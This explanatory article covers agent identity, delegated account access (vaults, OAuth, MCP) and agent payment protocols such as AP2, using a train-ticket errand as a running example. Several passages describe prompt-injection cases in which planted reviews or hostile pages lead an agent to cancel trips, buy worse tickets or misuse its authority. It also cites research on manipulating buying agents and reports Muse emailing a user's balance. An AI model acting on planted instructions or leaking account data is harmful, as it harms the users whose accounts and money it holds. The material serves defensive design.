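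An ID could also carry certificates, which are claims about the agent that somebody has checked. A certificate might list the tools the agent can use, describe how it handles sensitive data, or state how much it may do without human review. For the train errand, the operator might want to know that the agent asks its user before every purchase. The certifier would have to establish that this is true. It would also have to establish that the certificate still applies to the agent at the checkout, because the user may have modified the agent since the inspection.

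Certifiers can also be careless. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. They cite evidence that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without one. A certificate for agents could fail in the same way if the operators most eager to get it were those with the most to hide.

Identity binding would link an agent to a person or company that the law can hold responsible. Someone first verifies the identity, as a bank does when it opens an account, and then connects it to the agent or its actions. Chan and colleagues compare this to license plates, which connect a car to its owner through a registry. One use is to counter fraud that depends on fake identities, such as a scheme in which one person collected millions of dollars by using many fake accounts to stream computer-generated music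 on Spotify. An employer or an insurer might share responsibility with the user for what an agent does.

DNSid would give each agent a lasting identity linked to an existing domain name and backed by cryptographic proof, according to The Next Web's *A father of the internet wants to give AI agents an identity*. Its developer, Innovation Labs, has submitted the design to the internet's main standards body and is testing it with several cloud companies it hasn't named. Vint Cerf, who co-designed TCP/IP, the basic protocol for moving data across the internet, has joined the project's advisory council. He wants to know what authority an agent has, where that authority came from and who is accountable for it.

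A domain name shows only that whoever controls the name is behind the agent. That is useful if the name belongs to a well-known bank. But anyone can buy a new domain for a few dollars, so an unfamiliar name identifies a responsible person only if somebody has checked who bought it. Innovation Labs belongs to Identity Digital, which runs domain-name registries and would benefit if agents needed domain names.

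### Anonymity, small developers and gatekeepers

People have good reasons to use the web without giving their names. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that less anonymity could expose people to harassment, discourage whistleblowers and make people less willing to express unusual ideas. A less obvious problem is that agent IDs could let websites track people without knowing their names. A personal agent has one user, so if its ID stayed the same everywhere, websites could use it to follow that user from one site to the next.

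One reply is that identity binding doesn't have to make the user's identity public. A trusted intermediary could hold the user's name and release it only when someone had proper grounds, much as internet providers can identify a customer in a criminal investigation. The site might learn only that a real person is responsible. But hackers could steal the intermediary's valuable collection of names, and somebody would have to decide which requests for names to grant.

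*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a system that hides the bot operator's identity from the site. The operator registers with an "anchor", an organization that checks whether the operator meets published requirements, such as being a registered company, and issues a signed endorsement if it does. When the bot visits a site, it uses a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to show that it has a valid endorsement without revealing which one. In return, it gets a credential good for a limited number of requests.

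The proof includes a value calculated from the endorsement, the site's name and the current time period. If the bot applies to the same site twice in that period, the value is the same both times, so the bot can't use one endorsement to get a second allowance. The value differs between sites, so they can't use it to link the bot's visits.

Because of this anonymity, a site can't ban a particular bot or audit its behavior over time. A bot operator could also get extra allowances by registering repeatedly if registration took little money or effort. Rescorla and Barnes add that the design hasn't yet had significant security analysis. For the train errand, the design would be most useful while the agent is comparing fares, because once the agent logs in to buy a ticket, the site knows the account holder anyway.

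Small developers worry that if signing became normal, sites might refuse every bot that doesn't sign, making it harder for new bots to get started. Nottingham reports that participants at an IETF meeting argued that authentication would favor organizations that already have plenty of resources. Other critics worry that a site with finer control over bots could also block accessibility tools and agents that people rely on.

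Supporters reply that the current system is already bad for small developers. A large company can buy its own block of network addresses and build a reputation for it, whereas a small one has to rent addresses and may lose its reputation when it changes hosts. With a signature, a developer can keep its reputation when it moves, and publishing a key is much cheaper than buying addresses. This is a good answer on technical costs, but a site can still refuse a bot with a valid signature if it doesn't know the developer.

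That gives power to the companies that keep lists of known agents. Lee writes in *The age of agents* that Cloudflare recognizes an agent as a "signed agent" only if it also complies with Cloudflare's policy, and that developers apply through a form. Cloudflare therefore sets the rules for a category whose first members included its own Browser Rendering, along with ChatGPT agent and Browserbase. A Cloudflare employee and a Google employee wrote the protocol draft.

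The protocol doesn't require anyone's approval. Meunier and Major designed it to work between an agent and a site with no earlier relationship, so a site's operator can fetch the key and check the signature without Cloudflare. The IETF working group's charter also commits it to avoiding "architectural bottlenecks" and considering the effects on the openness of the web. But according to specification.website, most sites will probably get the protocol through the network company that already delivers their pages. Those sites may simply accept that company's list of recognized agents.

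The working group can't do much about this, because its charter excludes tracking or assigning reputations to particular bots. Anchors could spread the power more widely if sites could choose among many independent ones. But Rescorla and Barnes want bots to need only a few credentials, which is easiest when there are few anchors. They also note that a large delivery network might run its own anchor.

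## Giving the agent limited authority over accounts

An agent needs more than a provider's signature to use someone's account. To buy the train ticket, it also needs delegation, meaning that the user grants it part of their own authority at the booking site. Here, that is the authority to buy one ticket for under $200. Most websites can't accept such a limited grant, because an account usually has one login, which gives access to everything in it.

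### Four ways in

If the user tells the agent a password, the password becomes part of the text the model reads, and a planted instruction could make the agent pass it on. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* advises users never to paste passwords or security codes into a conversation.

An agent can work inside a session that the user has already logged in to on their own computer. OpenAI offers a Chrome extension for tasks that need the user's existing profile, cookies and open tabs. The user doesn't have to share a password, but the browser may also be logged in to accounts with their bank, employer and doctor. OpenAI tells users to check a site before they approve access to it.

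A password vault, which is a program that stores logins, can fill in the login form without showing the password to the model. Alternatively, the service can issue the agent a token, which is a string of characters that permits certain actions for a limited time.

| Way in | What the agent can do | What the site operator sees | How the user withdraws access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password told to the agent | Anything the user can do, including logging in again elsewhere | An ordinary login, perhaps from an unfamiliar place | Change the password and end all open sessions |
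| User's open session | Anything the logged-in user can do | The user's usual browser and cookies | Disconnect the agent from the browser, or log out |
| Vault fills in the login | Anything the logged-in user can do | An ordinary login, with the provider's signature if its browser signs requests | End the agent's session; disconnect the vault to prevent new logins |
| Token issued for the agent | Only what the token permits | The application's name and the permissions it holds | Cancel the token at the service; the password stays the same |

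The token is the only method that lets the site itself limit what the agent can do. The other methods all give the agent a logged-in browser with the user's full rights, so any narrower limit has to come from the provider.

### How a vault hides the password

The password manager 1Password added support for Claude in July 2026. When Claude reaches a login page, 1Password shows the user which login Claude is requesting and why, according to MacRumors' *1Password for Claude Lets AI Log In Without Seeing Your Passwords* (2026). If the user approves, 1Password fills in the form. According to 1Password, Claude stops reading the page until 1Password reports that it has submitted the login. 1Password then checks that the page isn't displaying the secret. Claude is told only which saved login it used. While Claude controls the browser, 1Password hides its own interface and blocks access to every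 other item. Anthropic says these last two restrictions apply even for users who haven't connected the two products.

In October, 1Password extended the service to other agents, including Muse and Dots, according to Engadget's *1Password will let you hand your data security over*. Each agent proves its identity to 1Password with a key before it can request a login. Muse also has its own vault. Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet, reports that the agent can't see unencrypted passwords or card details and in place of them uses surrogate tokens, which are useless to anyone who copies them out of the conversation.

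Since December 2, a dot can use logins from 1Password, ChatGPT's password manager or the one on the user's phone, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's help pages. The user can also type the password into a form that ChatGPT displays. Before ChatGPT's cloud browser shows such a form, a second model checks the request for signs of phishing, in which a fake page collects real passwords.

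With a dot, the form hides the password from the model but sends it to a browser that runs on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI says it doesn't store the password. Claude's version works in Chrome on the user's own Mac, so the password never passes through Anthropic's systems.

A vault is also an attractive target because it holds every login. In November 2026 someone broke into a 1Password employee's GitHub account. The attacker obtained some customers' names and email addresses but, according to 1Password, nothing from their vaults.

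### What a logged-in agent can still do

An agent that never sees the password can't leak it, try it at other sites, or supply it when a site asks for it again before a change of address. But Notebookcheck points out that once the login succeeds, the session cookie is enough to enter the account without the password or the second factor, the extra code that many sites require at login.

Suppose a dot has logged in to the booking site through a vault, and the model has never seen the password. If a planted review leads it to cancel the user's trip next month, the site receives a valid cookie and a click on "cancel", and cancels the trip. Even without an attacker, as Engadget notes, the agent can order the wrong product or book a vacation that nobody can cancel.

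The session can also outlast the approval. 1Password grants access for one task and doesn't carry it over to the next, but that limit applies to the vault, not to the booking site's session. A dot stays logged in until that session expires, so the user approves the login once and not on every visit. Disconnecting 1Password in ChatGPT's settings and clearing the dot's cookies are therefore separate steps, and Xcelcor lists only clearing cookies as the way to sign a dot out. A user who only disconnects the vault has probably left the dot logged in.

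OpenAI adds its own limits. Users must take over for the most sensitive actions, such as transferring money or changing a password, and a dot is designed to ask before it pays or books. These rules are useful, but only OpenAI enforces them. If one fails, the booking site has no rule of its own to stop the action, because it can't detect that the user meant to allow less.

Microsoft went further with the agent that repairs cloud systems. When one of the agent's tools requests a credential, Microsoft gives it a placeholder. The proxy outside the virtual machine replaces the placeholder with a real credential only if the request matches what the system approved, so the agent can use credentials without holding them.

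Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) compares this kind of proxy, which Cloudflare sells, with two simpler methods. A long-lived token placed inside the sandbox is the easiest to set up and the least secure, because the agent may leak it. An identity token, which the agent exchanges for very short-lived access, is safer, but many services don't accept one. A proxy works with services that have poor permission systems, because the developer can write the missing rules into it. For example, it could let an agent fetch pages from a site but block form submissions. A proxy suits a few well-understood services better than the open web, where someone would have to work out for each site which request buys a ticket and which one only chooses a seat.

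### OAuth step by step

OAuth moves the limit to the service that holds the account. Its current main version dates from 2012, and most people have used it when an app asked to see their calendar. Suppose the user in the train errand wants the agent to be able to send mail:

1. The provider registers its application with the mail company, which gives it an identifier.
2. When the user chooses to connect the mailbox, the provider sends the user's browser to the mail company's own website. The link contains the identifier, the permissions the agent wants, the address to return to and a scrambled version of a random secret that the provider has just made up.
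3. The user logs in there, so the provider never handles the password. The mail company shows which application is asking and for what.
4. If the user agrees, the mail company sends the browser back to the provider with a code that works once and expires within minutes.
5. The provider sends this code to the mail company together with the unscrambled secret. Someone who had intercepted the code wouldn't know the secret and couldn't use it.
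6. The mail company returns an access token, and the provider's software attaches it to each later request. The mail company checks that the token is valid and covers the requested action.

The permissions in the second step are called scopes. Gmail has one scope for sending mail and another for reading it. An agent with only the first can send the itinerary but can't search old messages, even if a hostile page tells it to. New abilities can require more scopes. When ChatGPT gained actions beyond search in the workplace chat service Slack, such as uploading files and joining channels, OpenAI warned in *ChatGPT Enterprise at Edu* (2026) that some of them might need further scopes or approval.

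Access tokens often last about an hour, which limits what a thief can do with a stolen one. The mail company can also issue a refresh token, which the provider exchanges for new access tokens so that the user doesn't have to log in every hour. An agent that watches fares for a week needs a refresh token. Because this token is more valuable to a thief than an access token, the provider should keep it away from the model and the sandbox. To withdraw access, the user removes the application on the mail company's settings page. The company then rejects the refresh token, although at some services an access token that was already issued keeps working until it expires.

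Scopes are usually broad. Gmail's sending scope lets an application email anyone, and there is no scope for emailing only one colleague. A 2023 extension to OAuth called Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396) replaces the list of scopes with a structured description, such as a payment of a stated amount to a named company. A booking site that supported it could show the user "one ticket, Friday, at most $200" and enforce those limits. The site has to build this first, and somebody has to turn the user's loosely worded request into precise conditions.

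### Reading a bank account without the power to pay

Banking made the same change before AI agents arrived. Budgeting apps used to ask customers for their bank passwords, log in as them and copy the figures off the page. An app that only needed to see last month's spending could also have moved money. Open banking replaced password sharing with connections that the bank provides. EU law requires banks to offer these connections to licensed companies when the customer consents, and treats reading an account and starting a payment as separate services. The customer approves the connection with the bank, usually through OAuth, and the company gets a token for that service alone. In Britain, a company that reads accounts must also ask the customer every 90 days whether it may continue.

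Claude's Personal Finance feature, which Anthropic launched in November 2026, follows the same division. Users can link bank and card accounts for analysis, but MacRumors reports that Claude has read-only access and cannot move or invest money. Dots can use a similar ChatGPT finance plugin, for example to notice that a subscription's price has gone up.

A read-only connection protects against a wrong payment much more firmly than an instruction not to pay, because the connection has no payment function to misuse. But it doesn't keep the information private, since an agent that can read a balance and send email can put the balance in an email, as Meta's staff complained Muse had done. The limit also covers only that connection. If the same agent can log in to the bank's ordinary website, it has the customer's full rights there, which is one reason some banks would rather block agents.

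### Naming both the user and the agent

An ordinary OAuth token identifies the user and the application, which is enough for a mail program. But when the application is ChatGPT, the request could come from a person typing a question, an agent that handles invoices or another agent that books travel, and the mail company may be unable to tell which one is making it.

The IETF's standard for exchanging one token for another (RFC 8693, from 2020) distinguishes impersonation from delegation. In impersonation, the new token names only the user, and the service treats whoever presents it as that user. In delegation, the token names both the user and the "actor", the party doing the work, in separate fields. The booking site could then record that the travel dot bought the ticket on the account holder's behalf. The site could also let agents buy tickets but not change passport details, and the user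 could revoke the travel dot's access without affecting the other dot's.

Such a record would settle part of the dispute over a wrong ticket, since the customer couldn't blame the agent for a purchase they had made themselves. But it wouldn't show that the customer wanted that ticket, because an agent misled by a planted review would present the same valid token.

### MCP and chains of agents

Many agents reach accounts through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An MCP server is a program that offers an AI application a set of tools, such as "search fares" or "send message". Authorization is optional in MCP, but a remote server that uses it follows OAuth. When the application first connects, the server rejects the request and directs it to the service that issues tokens. The application then takes the user through the steps above and specifies which MCP server the token is for.

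The server must reject tokens meant for any other server. It also must not forward the token it received to the mail company or booking site behind it, but must get a separate one. Otherwise a malicious server could collect its users' tokens and use them on other servers, and the booking site's records would show the wrong party making the request.

MCP's rules on tokens don't guarantee that the tools stay the same. Microsoft found that an MCP server could silently expand what it offered after the company had approved it, and the protocol had no way to detect this. A user who agreed to a tool that looks up timetables may later be running one that also changes bookings.

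OAuth's designers mainly had one user, one application and one service in mind. Suppose the user's agent asks a second company's agent to find the fare, and this second agent calls an MCP server, which contacts the booking site. The consent screen named only the user's own agent. Each party can exchange its token for a narrower one, but only at a service that trusts both sides, and there may be no such service for companies that have never dealt with each other. A token can list all the earlier actors in the chain, but RFC 8693 requires a service to base access decisions only on the user and the current actor. The list therefore helps investigators afterwards, but the booking site can't use it to refuse access.

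Withdrawing access also becomes slower. If every token lasts an hour and each party exchanges its token just before it expires, three exchanges extend the user's grant to almost four hours. The issuing service can prevent this by never letting a new token expire later than the one it replaces. Canceling the first token doesn't necessarily cancel the ones that came from it.

Another solution lets each party restrict what a token allows without asking anyone. In *Macaroons* (2014), Birgisson and colleagues at Google described credentials to which any holder can add a condition, such as "fares only" or "before 5 p.m.", that no later holder can remove. The first agent could therefore add conditions to the credential before passing it to the second company's agent. The booking site would have to accept this kind of credential, and most sites don't.

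### The confused deputy

A program with broad rights can do damage if someone without those rights tells it what to do. Norm Hardy named this problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). In his example, a company's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, was allowed to write in a system folder because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also tell the compiler where to save its debugging notes. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same folder. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

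The compiler had authority from two sources and had no way to separate them. An agent that reads a hostile page has a similar problem. It acts on a stranger's instruction using the user's authority over the mailbox, and the mail company receives a valid request. Narrow scopes reduce what the stranger can gain, but the stranger can still misuse any access the agent has.

MCP servers can have the same problem even when no model makes a mistake. Some of them connect many AI applications to one outside service and use a single identifier there for every application. Once a user has approved that identifier, the service may store the approval and skip the consent screen next time. An attacker can then register a malicious application with the MCP server and send the user a link. When the user opens it, the service skips the consent screen and issues a code, which the MCP server uses to give the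 attacker's application access. MCP's security guidance therefore calls for such servers to get the user's consent separately for each application.

Another version of this problem arises when colleagues share an agent. At Microsoft, a junior employee might ask the repair agent to do something that only an administrator may do. If the agent acts under its own powerful account, the request will succeed. Microsoft's rule is that the system may narrow the rights of the person asking but never widen them. Before the model starts to reason, the person's role determines which tools the agent has and which credentials the proxy will supply. This stops the junior employee, but it wouldn't protect an administrator whose agent reads a poisoned log file, because the agent would be using rights that the administrator has.

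Hardy proposed passing the authority along with the request. The user would give the compiler the right to write to one particular file, and the compiler would use only that right when writing the debugging notes. For the errand, the agent would get a credential for one ticket, created when the user makes the request.

### The ticket errand as a list of permissions

| Permission | For this errand | What could enforce the limit |
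|---|---|---|
| Search trains and fares | Needed | The agent can search without logging in |
| Read the traveler's name and discount card | Needed | A scope for reading the profile, if the site offers one |
| Buy one ticket for under $200 | Needs approval | A structured grant that states the price; otherwise only the provider's check |
| Change or cancel other trips | Not needed | Leaving out the scope; a full login always includes it |
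| Change the password or contact details | Not needed | Leaving out the scope; with a full login, the site may ask for the password again |
| Look up the colleague's address | Needed | A read-only scope for contacts |
| Read old mail | Not needed | Leaving out the scope for reading mail |
| Send the itinerary to one colleague | Needs approval | The provider's check on the recipient, because the mail scope covers everyone |
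| See the bank balance | Not needed | Leaving the bank unconnected |

If the service offers scopes, they work well for the reading permissions and the exclusions. They work worst for the purchase and the message, the two actions that most need a limit. For these, the user depends on the provider's own checks and on approval prompts, which are requests to confirm an action before the agent takes it.

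If a booking site has no OAuth connection, the agent has to use the person's login, which gives it everything listed in the table's rows for that site. OpenAI advises users to prefer a connected app or plugin when one can do the task. It lists more than 10,000 plugins, but there are far more websites that a person might want an agent to use. OpenAI is improving logins for sites without a plugin.

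### Who is writing the standards

The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, judged in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (October 2025) that OAuth already works reasonably well when an agent and its tools belong to one organization. In its view, the main gaps appear when agents work across organizations, start other agents or keep working after the user has left. It also argued that users should delegate authority to agents rather than let agents impersonate them, so that records show when an agent acted.

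The IETF's OAuth working group has been developing several drafts relevant to those gaps. One describes how to carry a user's identity and authority from one organization's systems to another's. Another defines "transaction tokens", which keep the details of the original request attached as it passes through a company's internal services. Senarath and Dissanayaka's *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (2025), a draft by individual engineers, would name the agent on the consent screen, so that users know they are authorizing an agent and not only the app it came from, and then in the token.

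The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on agent identity and authorization in February 2026. NIST proposed a demonstration project that would apply existing standards, including OAuth and MCP, to agents inside companies. It also asked how to give agents only the access they need and keep reliable records of what they did. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, which replace passwords, started a working group on agent authentication in April, according to Forkast.

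Nearly all of this work extends OAuth instead of replacing it, which makes adoption easier for companies that already issue tokens. NIST's focus on companies is sensible because an employer can require its own systems to accept tokens, but nobody can require that of a small booking site. Until such a site has a reason to offer a token that only lets an agent buy one ticket, agents will keep logging in as the customer.

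## Letting the agent pay

So far, the user's $200 limit on the train ticket has existed only in the conversation with the agent and in whatever checks the provider runs. When the agent pays, a bank and a card network also take part, and either could refuse the charge. But they can enforce the limit only if somebody gives it to them in a form they can check.

### What a card payment shows

When a shopper enters a card number on a website, the site's payment processor sends the number, security code and amount through a card network such as Visa to the issuer, the bank that provided the card. The issuer checks that the account is open and has enough credit, estimates the risk of fraud, and approves or declines the payment. Approval shows that somebody had the card's details, but not who that person was. If the issuer has doubts, it can ask the cardholder to confirm the purchase in a banking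 app or with a one-time code, through a procedure called 3-D Secure.

These checks work best when the buyer is at the screen. Kaushik, the chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, points out that a user may consent to an agent's purchase in advance and the purchase may happen later, without a visible checkout. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a ticket when the fare drops. The fare drops at 3 a.m., and the issuer sends a code to the user's phone. The seat may be gone by morning unless the agent can read the code, but if it can, the code no longer shows that a person approved the purchase.

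The card industry already handles payments made while the buyer is absent. A streaming subscriber, for example, approves the first payment, and the service then charges the card every month. But the subscriber has agreed to one company, one product and usually one price, whereas an agent may choose all three after the user has left. As Mastercard acknowledges, a payment can then be technically authorized without reflecting what the user intended.

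### A card number that works once

The simplest fix is to give the agent a card number that is worth little to a thief. American Express offered single-use numbers to online shoppers in 2000. Meta says Muse pays through Link, a wallet from the payment company Stripe that creates a one-time card for the purchase. The real number stays hidden, and a thief who copies the one-time number from the shop's records can't use it. If the number also has a spending limit, the issuer can approve a $184 fare but decline a $240 one, even if the agent has misread the page. Link also covers lost or damaged items, price drops and returns on eligible purchases, so some mistakes will cost the user less.

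ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on November 13, 2026, uses a payment token, a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date. The user adds a card once. When a dot is ready to buy, the wallet shows the merchant, the items, the total, the chosen card and any shipping or recurring charges, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Wallet With Visa, Mastercard, Amex*. The user approves the purchase with a fingerprint or face scan, and the card network issues a token for that transaction only, according to News' *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT Wallet to enable purchases through AI agents* (2026). The charge goes to the real card, with its usual rewards and dispute rights, but neither the dot nor the shop receives the real number.

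Shops can accept these tokens through their existing checkouts, but their fraud software may still reject them, according to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026). At launch, only adult US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro with US-issued cards could use the wallet.

The user also has to be there to approve each purchase. OpenAI eventually wants users to approve purchases in advance, within limits on spending, category or time period, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*. PayBox, from the cryptocurrency company MoonPay, caps spending more crudely, at the balance of a separate wallet. The user funds the wallet from a bank account or with cryptocurrency, and a Claude or ChatGPT agent spends from it, Fortune (2026) reported.

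All these methods limit what the agent can spend or what a thief can steal, but the issuer can't see what the user asked for. An agent with a one-time number capped at $200 can still buy a $190 ticket to the wrong city. ChatGPT Wallet records each approval, but in a dispute with OpenAI, a user would be better off with a record that the shop and the bank had also checked.

### Mandates and who signs them

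Google designed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which it announced in September 2025, to produce such a record. It relies on mandates, which are signed records of what a user has allowed an agent to buy and on what conditions. The current version, set out in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides the work among five parties:

- The shopping agent finds the product, fills the basket and requests approval.
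- The trusted surface is a screen that shows the user the proposed purchase and asks for consent. It can't use a language model, so a hijacked agent can propose a bad purchase but can't disguise it there.
- The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, holds the user's payment methods and releases a token for an approved purchase.
- The merchant sells the product.
- The merchant's payment processor collects the money.

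One company can play several of these parts. An agent's provider might also run the trusted surface and the wallet.

A checkout mandate specifies what the agent may buy, and the agent shows it to the merchant. A payment mandate specifies how much the agent may pay, to whom and with which card, and it goes to the credential provider, the processor and sometimes the card network. Either mandate can be closed, which ties it to one finished order, or open, which sets conditions for an order that doesn't exist yet.

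| Document | What it states | Who signs if the user is present | Who signs if the user is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merchant's offer | The exact order and price | Merchant | Merchant |
| Open mandates | Conditions, such as permitted shops, permitted items and a maximum price | Not needed | User, in advance |
| Closed mandates | Approval of this order and this payment | User | Agent |
| Receipts | Whether the order and the payment went through | Merchant and processor | Merchant and processor |

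AP2 offers two ways to produce the user's signature. In one, the user has a digital credential from an organization that merchants trust, and signs with the key tied to that credential. In the other, the agent's provider signs with its own key after the user consents. The second is easier to set up, but merchants have to trust each provider to have asked the user properly. If the user later denies having agreed, the main evidence against them is a document the provider signed.

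### A $184 ticket under a $200 cap

Suppose the user is at the screen when the agent finds a $184 ticket. The booking site signs an offer for it. The trusted surface shows the ticket, the price and the card, and signs both mandates once the user approves with a fingerprint. The agent takes the payment mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and returns a token. The agent then gives the token and the checkout mandate to the booking site, which checks that the order hasn't changed. The site's processor checks the payment mandate and takes the money. According to the specification, an ordinary online checkout can often do the same job, since the user sees and approves the final order anyway.

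AP2 adds more when the user wants the agent to buy a ticket as soon as the fare falls below $200:

1. On Monday, the agent repeats back what it thinks it should buy. The trusted surface shows the conditions: one ticket for any of several listed trains on Friday, from this booking site, for at most $200, with the permission expiring on Thursday. The user approves, which signs the open mandates. These include the agent's public key, so a thief who copied them would also need the agent's private key.
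2. On Wednesday, the fare falls to $184, and the booking site signs an offer at that price.
3. The agent creates closed mandates for this offer and signs them with its own key. Each contains a hash of the offer, a short code calculated from its text that changes if anyone alters it. This stops a thief from attaching the payment to a different order.
4. The credential provider receives both the open and the closed payment mandate. It checks the signatures, that $184 is within the $200 cap, and that the booking site is a permitted payee. Then it releases a token.
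5. The booking site checks the checkout mandates for the right shop, ticket and quantity. Its processor checks the payment, and the agent gets signed receipts.

If the agent tries to pay $204, the fourth step fails. The agent can still sign a closed mandate for that amount, but the credential provider has to refuse it.

The cap is in the payment mandate, so the booking site can make its offer without knowing that the user would pay up to $200. A site that knew might quote $199. For the same reason, if the user has approved three booking sites, the agent shows each one only its own entry.

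Version 0.2 is a poor match for the train errand in one respect. Its conditions on the order itself cover only which shops and items are acceptable, with each item listed by product code. That works for a particular pair of shoes, but for a train journey somebody has to list every acceptable ticket in advance. "The cheapest direct train before noon" would need a new kind of condition. AP2 lets developers define one, but a merchant whose software doesn't recognize it has to treat it as unmet. The merchant can then ask for the user to come back and approve the finished order.

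The $200 cap also applies to each payment, not the total, so it wouldn't stop an agent from spending $368 on two $184 tickets. AP2 therefore forbids an agent from reusing an open mandate unless it has received a signed rejection of its earlier attempt. It recommends ordinary code, outside the language model, as one way to enforce this. The credential provider, network or processor may also reject a second attempt, but the specification doesn't require this. A separate condition can set a total budget for repeated purchases.

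### The $199 ticket

Suppose the user's list includes a direct train at $184 and a slower one, with two changes, at $199. The agent believes a planted review that says the direct train is usually canceled, so it buys the $199 ticket, and the user pays $15 more for a worse journey. The booking site's offer is genuine, the train is on the list, the price is under the cap and all the signatures are valid, so everyone who checks the mandates approves the purchase.

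AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that preventing prompt injection is infeasible, treats every agent as a potential attacker, and tries to limit the damage one can do. In its sample purchase, an agent buys a $199 pair of sneakers under a $200 cap. The limit is valuable because a hijacked agent can't spend $2,000 or pay an account that the user hasn't permitted. But the mandates prove only that the purchase met the user's conditions. Users who set a high cap so that the agent interrupts them less also expose more money to a bad purchase.

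The mandates can still help after a mistake. An investigator can use the hashes to match the user's conditions with the merchant's offer and the receipts, and see whether anyone broke the conditions. For the $199 ticket, this would show that the agent had made a permitted purchase, but not that a false review had misled it. AP2 supplies evidence for a dispute but leaves others to decide who bears the loss.

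### How agents choose what to buy

Agents can also choose badly when nobody is attacking them. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop and randomly varied each product's position, price, rating, reviews and labels to measure how each affected AI agents' choices. All the models favored the top row, but different models favored different columns. The models were less likely to choose products with a "sponsored" tag and more likely to choose ones that the shop endorsed. The effects of price and ratings varied widely between models.

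The researchers also had a second AI system make small changes to a seller's product descriptions to suit the buying agents. In some cases, this substantially increased the seller's share of sales. In later tests, newer models did better when one product was clearly the best, but they still had position biases. Updating a model could also change which products it chose, so a seller might lose much of its business without changing anything.

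Pictures affect the choice too. In *Visual Persuasion* (2026), Cherep and colleagues used an image generator to edit product photos, for example by changing the lighting or background, then had models choose between images. The edits significantly changed which image the models chose. Shop photographers try to influence people in the same way, but software can test many versions of a photo on a model at little cost.

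Microsoft researchers simulated a market in which 100 customer agents bought from 300 business agents representing restaurants and home-improvement contractors (*Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025). The customer agents strongly tended to accept the first proposal they received, which gave fast replies a 10- to 30-fold advantage over better quality. Some businesses invented credentials or customer praise. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every manipulation the researchers tried, while two small open models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-4b, paid more to the dishonest businesses.

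The Microsoft figures are for 2025 models, and current ones may do better. But a strong position bias would matter even in the train errand, because the agent might choose a fare partly for its place on the page, which the booking site controls. A precise instruction, such as "the cheapest direct train", leaves less room for this bias than "a good ticket under $200". A provider could also show the model the same fares in several orders and check whether its choice changes.

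### What the other protocols prove

Several other protocols do different jobs from AP2, though their names make them sound like rivals. Eco, a stablecoin company, separates these jobs into authorization (establishing what the agent may do), checkout (placing the order) and settlement (moving the money).

Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google. According to Kaushik, AP2 defines how the parties express and share what a user has authorized, and Verifiable Intent is a way to prove it. Verifiable Intent links the user to a cryptographic key, often protected by the user's device, and records the limits the user has set. It can show the merchant one part of this record and the issuer another. It can work with AP2 or another protocol.

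Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, is closer to Web Bot Auth. An agent that Visa has approved signs its requests to a shop, and the signature covers whether the agent is browsing or paying. The request can include information that helps the shop recognize the customer. The protocol helps the shop decide whether to serve the agent, but it doesn't prove that the user set a $200 limit.

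OpenAI and Stripe wrote the Agentic Commerce Protocol for Instant Checkout, which let people buy inside ChatGPT from September 2025. ChatGPT sent the order to the merchant, which accepted or declined it and took payment through its usual processor. The payment token worked only for a specific merchant and amount, according to The Mobile Indian's *OpenAI Announces Instant Checkout in ChatGPT, Parental Controls Also Debut*. OpenAI later dropped Instant Checkout and told merchants to build apps in ChatGPT or take orders on their own sites, according to Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back*.

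x402, a payment protocol that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced in 2025, lets an agent pay without a card. It uses the code 402, which the web's basic protocol has long reserved for "payment required". When an agent requests something that costs money, the server replies with this code, a price and an address to pay. The agent's wallet signs a transfer of stablecoins, which are digital coins pegged to a currency such as the dollar, and the agent repeats the request with the signed payment attached. This suits very small purchases, such as a database query priced at a fraction of a cent, where card fees would exceed the price. But no card issuer is involved, so there is no chargeback if the seller delivers nothing.

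| Protocol | What a valid message proves | To whom | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | The purchase meets conditions that the user, or the provider on the user's behalf, signed | Merchant, credential provider, processor and sometimes the network | Whether the agent chose well |
| Verifiable Intent | A particular user approved particular limits | Merchant, card network and issuer | Whether the agent chose well |
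| Trusted Agent Protocol | An agent that Visa approved sent the request, to browse or to pay | Merchant | What the user told it to buy |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | The payment token is valid for this merchant and amount | Merchant and its processor | Whether another merchant had a better offer |
| x402 | The holder of a wallet's key authorized this transfer | Seller, or a service that checks payments for it | Who instructed the agent, and how to get the money back |

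A purchase can use more than one of these. For example, one of AP2's published examples settles through x402. The categories may also become harder to separate as agents start buying for themselves. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reports that OpenAI's coding agents could eventually use Visa credentials to buy computing power or online services within limits the user sets. Such purchases would also suit x402.

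### Who uses any of this?

When Google released version 0.2 of AP2, it also handed the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, and Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent. Two FIDO working groups, one on agent authentication and one on payments, are now developing the standards. Google's competitors should find it easier to adopt a protocol that an industry body controls. Kaushik mainly worries that without a common standard, companies will represent consent and conditions in incompatible ways. A $200 cap, for example, is useful only if every party agrees on whether it includes the booking fee.

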